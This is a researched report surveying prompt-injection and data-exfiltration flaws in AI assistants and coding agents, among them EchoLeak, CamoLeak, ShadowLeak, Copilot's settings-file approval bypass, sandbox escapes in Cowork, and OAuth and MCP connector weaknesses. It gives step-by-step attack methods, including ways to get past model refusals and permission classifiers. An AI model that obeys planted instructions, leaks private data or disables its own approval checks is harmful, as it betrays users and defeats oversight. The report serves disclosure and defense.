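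*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the email got past four defenses. One defense was a set of classifiers, models trained to recognize prompt injections, that Microsoft ran on incoming text. Aim worded the instructions as if they were for the email's recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifiers let them through.

Copilot also had to find the email in the mailbox. It searches for passages related to the user's question, so it would have retrieved a short message only for questions on one topic. Aim wrote a long email with sections on onboarding, leave and other staff matters, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on a range of subjects.

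The third defense removed links and images that pointed outside the company. It recognized the usual Markdown notation but not the "reference" style, which puts the address on a separate line below the text, so it didn't remove an image written in that style.

The remaining defense was the Content Security Policy, which allowed about 30 domains. Aim first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams preview service did not require an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, and the Teams server forwarded the request, including the private data, to the attacker.

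TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) records no exploitation by criminals. Microsoft thanked Aim for the report, but it is not known whether the company paid a bounty.

### CamoLeak

GitHub had a stronger defense than a list of domains. When someone puts an outside image in a project's description, GitHub replaces the image's address with one on Camo, its image proxy. Camo fetches the image, so the reader's browser never contacts the outside server. Each Camo address also carries a cryptographic signature that only GitHub can produce. A model cannot sign a new address containing stolen data, so Camo would reject that address.

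Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher got around this in June 2025. GitHub signs any outside image address that a user submits, so the researcher collected signed addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol. The researcher then used hidden instructions to make Copilot Chat spell out the private text with these images, as if in a game. The browser loaded the images, each a transparent pixel, in order. The order in which the requests reached the researcher's server revealed the private text, though none of the addresses contained private data. Rehberger had leaked the word "hi" from ChatGPT in much the same way 18 months earlier.

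The researcher put the instructions in a proposed code change, in a comment that Copilot could read but GitHub hid from people. When another user asked Copilot to explain the change, it had that user's permissions, so it could read their private projects. The researcher used this to extract the description of an unpublished vulnerability and to have Copilot search a victim's code for access keys to Amazon's cloud.

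Legit Security rated the flaw at 9.6 and reported it through HackerOne. GitHub stopped displaying all images in Copilot Chat, and the fix was in place by 14 August 2025. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates the news of the flaw to 8 October. Legit Security mentions no bounty, so any payment is unknown.

### SearchLeak

The list of domains that Aim published in 2025 included bing.com. A year later, an attack called SearchLeak used bing.com as a relay to target the enterprise search in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the attack in three parts.

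The first was a link to Microsoft's own site. Copilot's search page accepts a query in its address, and the model treated that query as instructions. A victim who clicked the link started a search of their mailbox without typing anything.

The second was that Microsoft made the model's HTML harmless only once the answer was complete, by marking the whole answer as code, which browsers show as plain text. Copilot displays answers while the model is still writing them, so the page briefly contained a working image tag, and the browser sent the request before the answer was cleaned up.

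The third was Bing's search-by-image feature, which fetches a picture from any address it receives. The victim's browser was allowed to contact Bing, and Bing's server then contacted the attacker's. In the demonstration, the attacker's server logged a request whose file path contained an email's subject line, including a security code. Because the request came from Bing, a company watching for connections to unfamiliar servers would have seen only Microsoft addresses.

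The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026 and rated the flaw critical. Varonis published its report on 15 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, and does not mention a bounty. The report recommends cleaning the model's output before the browser displays any of it, and checking every allowed domain for services that fetch other addresses.

### ChatGPhish

In 2026, ChatGPT could still automatically load images from other websites. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* demonstrated this using Firefox's feature for summarizing a page with ChatGPT. Text added to a page made ChatGPT add a fake security alert after its summary, with a link or a QR code. A QR code is useful to a scammer because the victim scans it with a phone, where the computer's protections against dangerous links do not apply.

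The leak was much smaller than in the other cases. The attacker's server received the user's IP address, browser and the time of the answer, but Permiso did not extract any text from the conversation. Permiso's images had fixed addresses, and OpenAI's check may well allow an address that contains nothing private. The attack therefore doesn't show that the older leak had returned in full. It is more serious as a way to put a scam inside an answer that users trust.

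Permiso reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI marked it "Not Reproducible" a day later. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was marked "Not Applicable" and then a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso published its findings on 29 May and mentions neither a fix nor a payment.

### Why the flaw keeps returning

Vendors have known since 2023 how to stop these leaks, but each company has many pages that display a chatbot's answers, and the protection has to be added to every one, including each new interface. GitHub attributed a Copilot leak to "insecure output handling" in Copilot's interfaces, in a summary reproduced in Vulners' *GitHub*. OpenAI added its check to the web app before the iPhone app, and overlooked the page where developers read the logs of their own AI applications. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API logs insecurely render AI ouputs* showed that an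 image could leak data from that page when a developer opened a logged conversation, even if the original application had never displayed the image. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published, and began work on a fix.

Lists of allowed domains also go out of date in ways that are hard to notice. A domain can expire, or a previously safe domain can gain a service that fetches outside addresses. Large companies run many services under one name, and the engineers who maintain a chat page are unlikely to know them all. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues that a list should therefore specify the domain, who owns each address, and what the service there does. Even a list narrowed to specific addresses has a gap, because browsers ignore everything after the domain name when they check a redirected request against the list.

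Vendors have also disagreed about whether the behavior is a flaw. OpenAI first declined to fix it. Google had paid for the Vertex AI report, but in November 2025 it called an image leak in its coding tool Antigravity "intended behavior", according to the finder, whom Willison quotes. Removing images from answers would take a useful feature away from every user to stop an attack that few will encounter.

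Willison argues that vendors should accept this drawback. This kind of attack needs private data, text from a stranger and a way to send data out, and the third is usually the easiest to remove. Filters that look for malicious text will always miss some of it. EchoLeak supports the argument, since Microsoft's classifiers failed to catch an email that merely avoided mentioning AI. However, blocking images does not prevent every leak, because an assistant can still offer a link for the user to click or send data through a browsing tool.

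The partial fixes have made the attack harder. In 2023, a single planted comment was enough to steal data from Bing Chat, whereas SearchLeak needed three weaknesses and a click, and CamoLeak needed a signed image prepared for each character. But EchoLeak, CamoLeak and SearchLeak each reached a far larger amount of private data than the Bing attack, because by then the assistants could search a whole mailbox or a company's private code.

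## What changed when assistants could browse, run code and act?

An image leak works only if the chat page loads the image. An assistant with a tool for opening web addresses can send the request itself, so a list of allowed image domains or a "Show Image" button doesn't stop the leak. If the assistant can also run commands, an attacker can use planted text to take control of a computer as well as leak what is on it. Many assistants now have both kinds of tool and work as agents, making one tool call after another until they finish a task.

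In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. An assistant with a memory or a linked mailbox already has private data, and a browsing tool adds the other two. The blogger dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie* that reading pages is enough to cause a leak. Claude's tool for fetching pages leaked personal details even though it cannot submit a form or post a message.

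### One letter per link

Anthropic had designed that tool to prevent leaks. When the company released it to developers in September 2025, Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in the user's messages, in search results or on pages it had fetched. The software enforced this rule even if planted text fooled Claude. For example, if the text persuaded Claude to add the user's name to an attacker's address, the software would refuse to open the resulting address because it was new.

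In July 2026, Ayush Paul published a way around it, which Willison (2026) explains in *15th July 2026*:

1. The user asks Claude to look at the website of a coffee shop, which Paul had invented.
2. The site recognizes Claude by a label that the tool sends with every request, and returns a page that human visitors never see.
3. The page claims that AI assistants must identify their users, and that Claude can do this by following alphabetical links to the user's profile.
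4. Claude follows the link for the first letter of the user's name. The next page offers links for the second letter, and so on.
5. The site's server records which links Claude opened.

For a user called Ann, the log would show requests for pages ending in "a", "an" and "ann". Claude took each link from a page it had just fetched, so it never made up an address. Paul obtained the user's name, employer and home city from Claude's memory of earlier conversations. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* points out that people often use their home town as the answer to a security question.

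Anthropic closed the route by stopping the tool from following links it finds on fetched pages. The company paid no bounty and told Paul it had already identified the flaw internally.

The original rule stopped Claude from writing data into an address, but Claude's choice among existing addresses also conveys data. With 26 links, each choice reveals one letter. CamoLeak had used the same idea with images a year earlier.

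### Getting past ChatGPT's browsing model

OpenAI tried to keep private data away from the model that reads web pages. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) found that ChatGPT passes browsing to a second, less capable model called SearchGPT. Text planted in web pages easily hijacked SearchGPT, but could not make it leak the user's memories or conversation because it cannot see them.

Tenable got around this by having SearchGPT pass the attack on to ChatGPT. The planted text made SearchGPT end its summary with new instructions. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT processed the conversation again and followed the instructions, which looked like part of its own earlier answer. The user would normally have seen them too, but a display bug in ChatGPT's web page hid most of the opening line of a code block, so Tenable put the instructions there.

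The first instructions could come from a comment under a blog post that the user asked ChatGPT to summarize. Tenable also made a website about an invented team, the "LLM Ninjas", and showed the planted instructions only to OpenAI's software. When a user asked ChatGPT about the team, the researchers controlled the answer, even though the user hadn't named or visited the site. The instructions could also come from a link to ChatGPT with a prompt in its address, which ChatGPT submitted as soon as the user clicked the link.

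Tenable showed that private data could leak from ChatGPT through image links. OpenAI's URL check always approved bing.com, and Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the listed site. Tenable got one page for each letter of the alphabet into Bing's index, then used the links to those pages to spell out private text. It could also make ChatGPT save an instruction to repeat the leak in every later conversation.

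Tenable had reported the Bing weakness to OpenAI on 10 December 2024. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged the report that day, but Tenable then asked for updates six times and published before the flaw was fixed. OpenAI accepted the report by email, so it may never have entered the bounty program on Bugcrowd. By November 2025 the two companies had fixed some of the seven flaws and techniques in HackedGPT, but several demonstrations still worked with GPT-5.

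### ShadowLeak and its sequel

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that began with an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring. Its text, which an attacker could make invisible, included instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and look them up on the attacker's "compliance" site. The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. When the victim asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail, the agent put the employee's details into a web address and opened it.

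The request left from OpenAI's servers. Nothing appeared on the user's screen, and an employer could not have detected the request by monitoring its own computers and network. OpenAI was already checking the addresses of images, but Radware found no comparable limit on which sites the agent could contact.

At first, the model refused both a plain request to send personal data and one disguised as the user's own. It also treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools, learned the name of the one that opens addresses, and named it in the email. They also told the agent that any failures were network problems and that it should retry. This worked some of the time, but the agent often left out the personal data. Finally, they told it to encode the data in Base64, a common notation that anyone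 can reverse, and described this as a security measure. The attack then succeeded in every test. Radware attributes this to the model encoding the data before the request reached a later safety layer, which received only a harmless-looking string.

Radware reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

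The fix barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses, much like Anthropic's rule for Claude, and failed for the same reason. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker's email contained a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them one at a time. To keep the characters in order, the researchers numbered the addresses by position, so a block of ten characters needed 360 of them. They also had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same message to each.

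Radware reported this version on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, nearly seven months before Paul published the attack on Claude. Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* reports that ChatGPT would now open a link from an email only if the link was in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it. This rule is stricter, but a public index can contain an attacker's pages, and Tenable had already got a page for each letter of the alphabet into Bing's index.

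### Actions that skip the approval prompt

Many agents ask the user before they do anything risky. This protects the user only if the vendor has identified every risky action. Operator, an early OpenAI agent for using websites, asked before submitting a form. Willison's *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”* recounts how Rehberger got around this check in February 2025 with a page that sent text to the server as it was typed. Planted text on GitHub led Operator to copy a private email address from the user's Hacker News account into the page's text box, which leaked the address even though Operator never submitted a form.

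Microsoft made a similar mistake with Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a company's email, files and Teams chats. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts a message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found an exception for messages to the user. These messages stay in the user's own account, but they can contain an outside image that leaks data when the user opens the message.

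PromptArmor put its instructions in a skill, a file that teaches an agent how to do a particular task. People often download skills from strangers. Five of the 81 lines in PromptArmor's file were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork fetched links that let anyone who had them download the user's recent files, and put those links in the addresses of images in a Teams message. Once the user opened Teams, the attacker could download the files. No approval prompt appeared, and Cowork's activity log didn't show the malicious part of the message.

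The attack worked in all five trials. Cowork searched more thoroughly for recent documents, and so leaked more of them, with Claude Opus 4.7 selected than on its automatic setting, which sometimes used a smaller model.

PromptArmor published the finding as a risk in the product's design and announced no fix. Administrators can block file downloads, but this also stops users from opening the affected files in Word or Excel.

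A second Cowork flaw gave an attacker much more control. Cowork runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no access to outside servers. A service outside the sandbox copied files into it and accepted any web address as the source. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026) describes a skill with a malicious script that used this service to fetch commands from the attacker's server. The script ran them and sent back the results in the address of its next request. The attacker could read the user's mail and files this way, even after the user clicked stop, because the script kept running in the background. Microsoft received the report on 24 June 2026 and confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw.

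Claude Cowork, Anthropic's similar agent, could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own service for developers. In January 2026, PromptArmor planted instructions that included an attacker's access key for that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025) describes a similar leak through the company's file service, which Rehberger had already reported to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. The report was closed as out of scope an hour later, but Anthropic said on 30 October that this had been an error and that such leaks were in scope.

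### From planted text to running code

In October 2024, Rehberger made a web page that told visitors to download and run a "support tool". Claude was operating a desktop computer in an Anthropic demonstration and followed the instructions, which gave Rehberger's server control of the computer. Anthropic had warned users of the demonstration about this risk. Coding agents can also download and run programs on programmers' own computers, and most rely on an approval prompt to prevent a stranger's text from triggering such actions.

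GitHub Copilot's agent could switch its own prompt off. It needed approval to run a command but not to edit files in the project, and one of those files held its settings. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains the attack, which became CVE-2025-53773:

1. An attacker plants instructions in a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. A programmer asks Copilot to work with that text.
3. Copilot adds a line to the settings file that turns off all approval prompts. The editor saves the change at once and applies it.
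4. Copilot runs the attacker's command.

Rehberger first used this to open the calculator, a traditional harmless demonstration, and then to download malware that gave him remote control of the computer. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. A version with invisible text worked less reliably, and some models refused to follow it.

Microsoft rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10 and considered exploitation "less likely", according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025). When Rehberger reported it on 29 June 2025, Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue, then fixed it in August. GCVE (2025) lists Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 as the first safe version in that series.

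Copilot now had to ask before it changed the settings file, but Hacktron later found a way around the approval prompt. A patch, which is a list of changes to files, can also rename a file, and Copilot's patch tool did not check the new name. Planted text could therefore make Copilot write a harmless file and rename it over a sensitive one. Many programmers run two agents in the same project, and Rehberger found in September 2025 that an agent that cannot change its own settings may still be able to change the other's.

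Claude Code analyzes each command the model proposes to determine whether to ask the user for approval. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) describes an error in that analysis. The command "find" normally locates files, but it can also start other programs, and Claude Code could let it do so without asking. An attacker who got planted text into the agent's context could then run commands on the user's computer. OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 7.7. Anthropic sent users the fix through automatic updates and thanked HackerOne user alexbernier.

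An advisory published three days later covered a flaw more like Copilot's. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) describes how two chained commands could write to Claude Code's own settings folder if the user had turned on automatic acceptance of edits.

Errors like these are hard to avoid, because command languages offer many ways to write the same thing. Slides from Black Hat (2026), a security conference, give an example from Google's Gemini CLI. Its checker listed every command in a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language, and examined each one. PowerShell can also run code through a method call, which doesn't count as a command, so the checker missed that code and found only a harmless command to list files. The researchers had reported four such flaws in Claude Code, which led to two CVEs. Eleven reports on Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Kiro and Copilot led to none, so counting CVEs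 would make Claude Code look like the least safe of the six.

Anthropic has since made "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, the default in Claude Code. In August 2026, Rehberger reported an attack that succeeded against it about 80% of the time. Claude unpacked an archive and ran a short program that used a standard Python module, but Python instead ran a malicious file with the module's name from the unpacked folder. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys in reach, so that an attacker who gets past the prompt gains little.

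### Coding agents with nobody watching

Companies also run coding agents that start automatically on GitHub, like the ones in Guan's "Comment and Control" attack. According to a ThreatCluster copy of Guan's write-up, GitHub had protected its Copilot agent better than the other two. It had a network firewall and a scan for secrets in the agent's output besides the filter on keys, but Guan bypassed all three.

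An attack on such an agent can work without involving the model. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that runs Claude Code on GitHub. When someone proposed a change to a project, the software loaded a settings file from the proposed version. That file could name an MCP server, a program that gives an agent extra tools, and the software started it without approval. An attacker only had to propose a change and wait for a trusted member of the project to call the agent, for example in a comment. The attacker's program could then read the project's keys. This is a conventional finding because the program ran regardless of what the model did.

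Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February 2026. HackerOne's automated triage marked the report as informative the next day, classifying the flaw as a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report the same day. Anthropic first rated the flaw low severity, later raised it to medium, and released a fix in March.

The clearest record of paid agent findings in the second half of 2026 also concerns this software. Rankiteo's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports on research by Meged, of the security company Novee, who tested coding agents in their default configurations. Claude Code's GitHub agent approved commands that only read data, but then automatically published their output or passed it to a later stage with more permissions. Anthropic patched successive bypasses, but Meged's last attack recovered secrets through a channel that none of the patches covered. Anthropic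 paid bounties for the successive findings, but the amounts are unknown.

eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes what appears to be the same research. A single malicious GitHub issue could lead to code execution or stolen credentials in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic's flaw received CVE-2026-54316.

### When the vendor already knows

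PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use a web page posing as a programming guide to steal a programmer's Amazon cloud keys through Antigravity, the coding tool Google released in November 2025. Hidden instructions on the page, in type one pixel high, told the Gemini model to collect the keys and open a web address containing them. Antigravity blocked its file-reading tools from the file that held the keys, so Gemini read the file through the command line. Antigravity's browser could open only approved domains, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see every request it receives.

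Willison noted that Google's page for bug hunters listed data exfiltration and code execution through Antigravity's browser agent as "known issues". Google said it was working on fixes, but reports of these flaws were not eligible for a reward.

In the table, "unknown" means that the available account mentions no bounty.

| Case | What the user had to do | Fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's page-fetching tool | Ask about a website | Tool no longer follows links on fetched pages | None; already known |
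| HackedGPT | Ask a question, then send another message | Partial by November 2025 | Unknown |
| ShadowLeak | Ask for research on recent email | August 2025 | Unknown |
| ZombieAgent | Ask ChatGPT to do something in Gmail | December 2025 | Unknown |
| Copilot Cowork, file links | Add a skill, use it, open a Teams message | None announced | Unknown |
| Copilot Cowork, sandbox | Add a skill and use it | August 2026 | Unknown |
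| Claude Cowork | Give the agent a file with planted text | Unknown | Unknown |
| Copilot settings file | Ask Copilot to work with planted text | August 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Code "find" command | Let the agent read planted text | February 2026 or earlier | Unknown |
| Claude Code on GitHub (Tenable) | Call the agent on a proposed change | March 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Code on GitHub (Novee) | Nothing, if the agent answers new issues | Several patches | Paid, amounts unknown |
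| Antigravity | Ask for help with an online guide | In progress in November 2025 | Ineligible; known issue |

A vendor can fairly refuse to pay for a report of a problem it already knows about, since the report gives it nothing new to fix. Anthropic warned in its May 2026 rules that it was rebuilding the part of Claude Code that asks permission to run commands, and that it would probably close reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt as duplicates. Google's list and Anthropic's warning at least let researchers check before they spend weeks on an attack.

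Paul had no such notice, and nobody outside Anthropic can verify when the company found the flaw. Its claim is plausible, however, because Anthropic stated in its September 2025 documentation that Claude could open links from fetched pages, and warned of "residual risk". Microsoft's answer to Rehberger is easier to believe because at least two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, had found the Copilot flaw independently.

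Some vendors leave customers to protect themselves from known flaws. In 2025, Zenity showed that a customer's support message could make the coding tool Cursor leak a programmer's login token. The message called the token a "rotten apple" because models often refuse requests to steal keys. Cursor replied that this was "a known issue" and advised users to connect the tool only to trusted content. Willison considers that advice hard to follow because an attacker's text can reach the model in many ways.

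## What went wrong when assistants were connected to other services?

A connector lets an assistant read or act in another service for the user. Unlike a browser or command line that the assistant's vendor provides and controls, a connector often involves the vendor, the connector's maker and the service itself. A check can be missed because each assumes that another has made it. Some flaws let an attacker interfere while a user was giving a connector access to an account. Others let attackers plant text to misuse access that the user had properly given. Still others were in the connector's own server and did not depend on a user's approval.

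### How a user approves a connector

Most connectors to private accounts use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to another without handing over a password. Suppose a user wants to link an assistant to their GitHub account:

1. The assistant makes a request by sending the user's browser to GitHub. The request contains the assistant's ID, the permissions it needs, a redirect address for the reply and a random value called the state. GitHub must check that the redirect address belongs to the assistant.
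2. GitHub asks for the user's consent. It must check that the person approving the request owns the account, and it must show which program is asking.
3. GitHub sends the browser back to the redirect address with a short-lived code. The assistant must check that the state that comes back is the one it gave to this browser.
4. The assistant's server exchanges the code for an access token and sends the token with each later request. Any server that receives a token must check that it is genuine, has not expired and was issued for use there.

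In the third step, the browser sends the assistant a request like this:

```
GET /callback?code=8f3kQ2&state=c91be7
```

The code represents the user's approval, so an attacker who receives it may be able to exchange it for a token. The state prevents the reverse attack, in which an attacker completes the first two steps with their own account, stops before the third, and gets a victim's browser to deliver the attacker's code.

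### Salt Labs and the ChatGPT plugins

ChatGPT's first connectors, called plugins, had flaws in three of these checks. The research team Salt Labs found the flaws, and its parent company, Salt Security (2024), announced them on 13 March 2024.

ChatGPT itself handled the state incorrectly. When a user installed a plugin, the plugin's website sent a code to ChatGPT through the user's browser. According to TechTarget, an attacker could guess the state sent with the code. An attacker could therefore approve their own plugin and send a victim the link that completed the installation. ChatGPT then installed the plugin on the victim's account without asking for confirmation, according to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT Plugin Vulnerabilities Exposed Data, Accounts*. Salt, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Researchers found multiple flaws in ChatGPT plugins*, wrote that such a plugin could instruct ChatGPT to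 forward almost any chat data, including passwords, to the plugin's owner. TechTarget suggests that the attack might have worked even without a click, which is plausible because a web page can make a visitor's browser send a request automatically.

PluginLab, a service that developers used to build plugins, would issue a code for any member whose ID appeared in a request, without checking that the request came from that member. The ID was a hash of the member's email address, a fixed string that anyone who knew the address could compute. One plugin built with PluginLab, AskTheCode, answered questions about a user's projects on GitHub. An attacker could get a code for the victim, use it to connect AskTheCode to the attacker's own ChatGPT account, and read the victim's private projects without the victim doing anything.

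Several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI, did not check the redirect address. An attacker could put their own address in an approval link, and a victim who clicked it would send their plugin credentials to the attacker. TechTarget points out that this mistake is much older than ChatGPT.

All three are conventional findings, since none depended on anything the model wrote. SC Media reports that Salt contacted OpenAI in July 2023 and the plugin developers in September, and that all the flaws had been fixed by the time Salt published. OpenAI's bounty program was already open and covered ChatGPT, and so presumably the installation flaw, but its rules did not authorize researchers to test plugins made by other people. Any reward for finding a flaw in AskTheCode had to come from its makers. It is not known whether anyone paid Salt. Salt also asked OpenAI to make its documentation for plugin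 developers clearer.

A similar flaw appeared in July 2026 in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies set up to work for their staff. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes how Zenity used a forged request to create an agent inside a company's ChatGPT. An employee who fell for one phishing message would have started an agent that the attacker controlled remotely. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but whether it paid for the report is unknown.

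### Calling an approved plugin against the user's wishes

A connector can pass every OAuth check and still be used against the user. Once the user has approved it, the model controls when it is called, and planted text can influence the model. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, because a program with legitimate authority is tricked into using it for someone else.

Johann Rehberger first noticed the problem when text on a web page made ChatGPT search for flights with the Expedia plugin. That only wasted the user's time, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more power and chose Zapier, which could read a user's email, files and Slack messages. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes the attack, which Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called the first working example they had seen of private data stolen through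 ChatGPT's plugins:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page with WebPilot, a browsing plugin.
2. Text planted on the page tells ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier and summarize it.
3. ChatGPT adds the summary to the attacker's web address and opens that address with WebPilot.

The user had given ChatGPT access to the mailbox, so Zapier received a valid token and a normal request. Zapier could not determine whether the user or a stranger's web page had prompted the request.

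Zapier responded by having users confirm each action on its own website while logged in. A confirmation link in the chat that worked without a login would not have been enough, because planted text could have told ChatGPT to open it. Saif complained in an OpenAI developer forum post, *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, that approving every request on another site made a plugin worse to use, and asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem.

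OpenAI responded by telling plugin makers it would reject plugins that took actions without asking the user first. Rehberger tested whether OpenAI enforced this rule. Of 445 approved plugins, 51 used OAuth and so probably had access to private accounts. Rehberger tried a few of these and found more that an attacker could exploit with planted text. According to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, a web page could cause one of them, Chat with Code, to make all of a user's private GitHub projects public.

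Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such flaws at least four times and received little response. Some plugin makers did not answer emails. Then a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT, with the Chat with Code plugin enabled, had posted an issue on GitHub unprompted, apparently by accident. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, the story reached the front page of Hacker News, and OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours later because it lacked a confirmation step. Other plugins remained vulnerable.

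Rehberger argued that OpenAI should fix the problem in ChatGPT itself, for instance by blocking one plugin's output from triggering another plugin unless the user allowed it. This seems right for 2023, when only ChatGPT, which OpenAI controlled, could detect that an instruction had come from a web page. A fix there would also have protected users of plugins whose makers never replied. But asking users to confirm only actions that change something would not have been enough, because the Zapier attack only read an email and opened a page.

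Connector makers can still limit the damage without knowing where an instruction came from. *CVE-2026-18655* (2026), a notice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a flaw in a connector for message brokers, which pass messages between programs. Planted text could give the assistant an attacker's address in place of the real broker's, and the connector would then send the broker's password or an OAuth token there. AWS fixed this in version 2.0.24. In November 2026 it disclosed the same weakness in a database connector, listed as CVE-2026-126681 in stack.watch's *Amazon Aws* (2026). Both findings combine an AI weakness, that planted text could mislead the assistant, with an ordinary software flaw, that the connector would send a secret to any address it was given.

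### One protocol, many connectors

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and it became the common standard for connectors. A company publishes an MCP server with a list of tools, such as "search orders" or "send invoice". The assistant's software fetches the list, and the model can then call these tools like any others. The same server can work with many assistants, so the company no longer needs to build a plugin for each.

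This openness caused trouble with OAuth. A login system normally keeps a list of the programs that may ask for access, along with their redirect addresses. An assistant that can connect to any MCP server will encounter login systems that don't have it on their lists. The protocol's solution was to let programs register themselves automatically, but Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* found that only 27 of the 660 login systems it tested supported this. Companies probably did not want strangers registering programs with the system that guards their customers' accounts.

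Many companies instead put the MCP server between the assistants and the company's login system. The server accepted registrations from any assistant, then requested access from the login system under its own single ID. Users therefore went through OAuth twice, and the login system could not distinguish one assistant from another. Once a user had approved the MCP server, the login system might skip the approval prompt for later requests, even if a different program was behind them.

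Obsidian exploited this in the MCP server of Square, a payments company:

1. The attacker registers a fake assistant with the MCP server and gives the attacker's own redirect address.
2. The attacker starts to connect the fake assistant and approves it on the MCP server's consent page.
3. The MCP server sends the attacker's browser on to Square's login system. The attacker stops there, copies the link and sends it to a merchant.
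4. The merchant, who has used Square's MCP server before, clicks the link. Square's login system recognizes the MCP server's ID and asks nothing.
5. The MCP server sends a code for the merchant's account to the attacker's address.

With that code, the attacker could get a token and read the merchant's transactions and bank details. The attack got past three checks because the attacker had given the consent, the MCP server did not tie the state to the browser that started the process, and anyone could register any redirect address.

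Square marked Obsidian's report as a duplicate, so Obsidian probably earned nothing. It is not known whether the first finder was paid. Square's fix restricted the redirect addresses that new programs could register. Programs registered before the fix kept their addresses, so an attacker who had registered one could still use the attack.

Obsidian found similar flaws at other companies and reported them in July and August 2025. One company showed no consent page, but the rules of its disclosure program prevented Obsidian from naming it. Obsidian says the vendors had fixed the flaws by late September.

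The usual fix is to set a cookie in the browser that gives consent and reject any reply that comes through a different browser. Obsidian showed with Wix's MCP server that this can also fail. An attacker who controls any subdomain of a site can often set cookies for the whole site, and can therefore put their own cookie in the victim's browser. Obsidian simulated the subdomain on its own computer, so the test proves that the cookie was weak but doesn't prove that an attacker could have reached Wix's customers at the time. A cookie prefix that browsers tie to one exact address prevents this attack.

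The protocol's maintainers added guidance on these attacks on 25 November 2025. They also adopted a safer replacement for automatic registration, but only 3 of the 78 login systems that Obsidian later tested supported it.

### Tokens for the wrong server and users in the wrong group

The last OAuth check, on the token itself, failed in a connector that lets assistants run commands in a customer's Amazon cloud account. AWS (2026) announced on 27 October 2026 that its AWS API MCP Server had verified a token's signature, issuer and expiry date, but not which application the token was for. The flaw, CVE-2026-115413, affected versions from 1.3.0 up to the fix in 1.6.0 when the operator had set the server to accept OAuth logins.

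Zuplo's *Token audience validation failed* explains why the missing check matters. An MCP server must refuse any token that names another server as its audience, even if the token is genuine. A company may use one login system for dozens of applications. If the MCP server accepts tokens meant for any of them, someone with access to a lunch-ordering app could use that app's token to give commands in the cloud account.

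The same connector had two other authorization flaws that year. Operators can write a policy that forbids certain commands. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), if the server failed to load the data for this policy at startup, it kept running without checking commands against the policy. CVE-2026-125271, disclosed in November, let forbidden commands through if their names contained several capital letters in a row.

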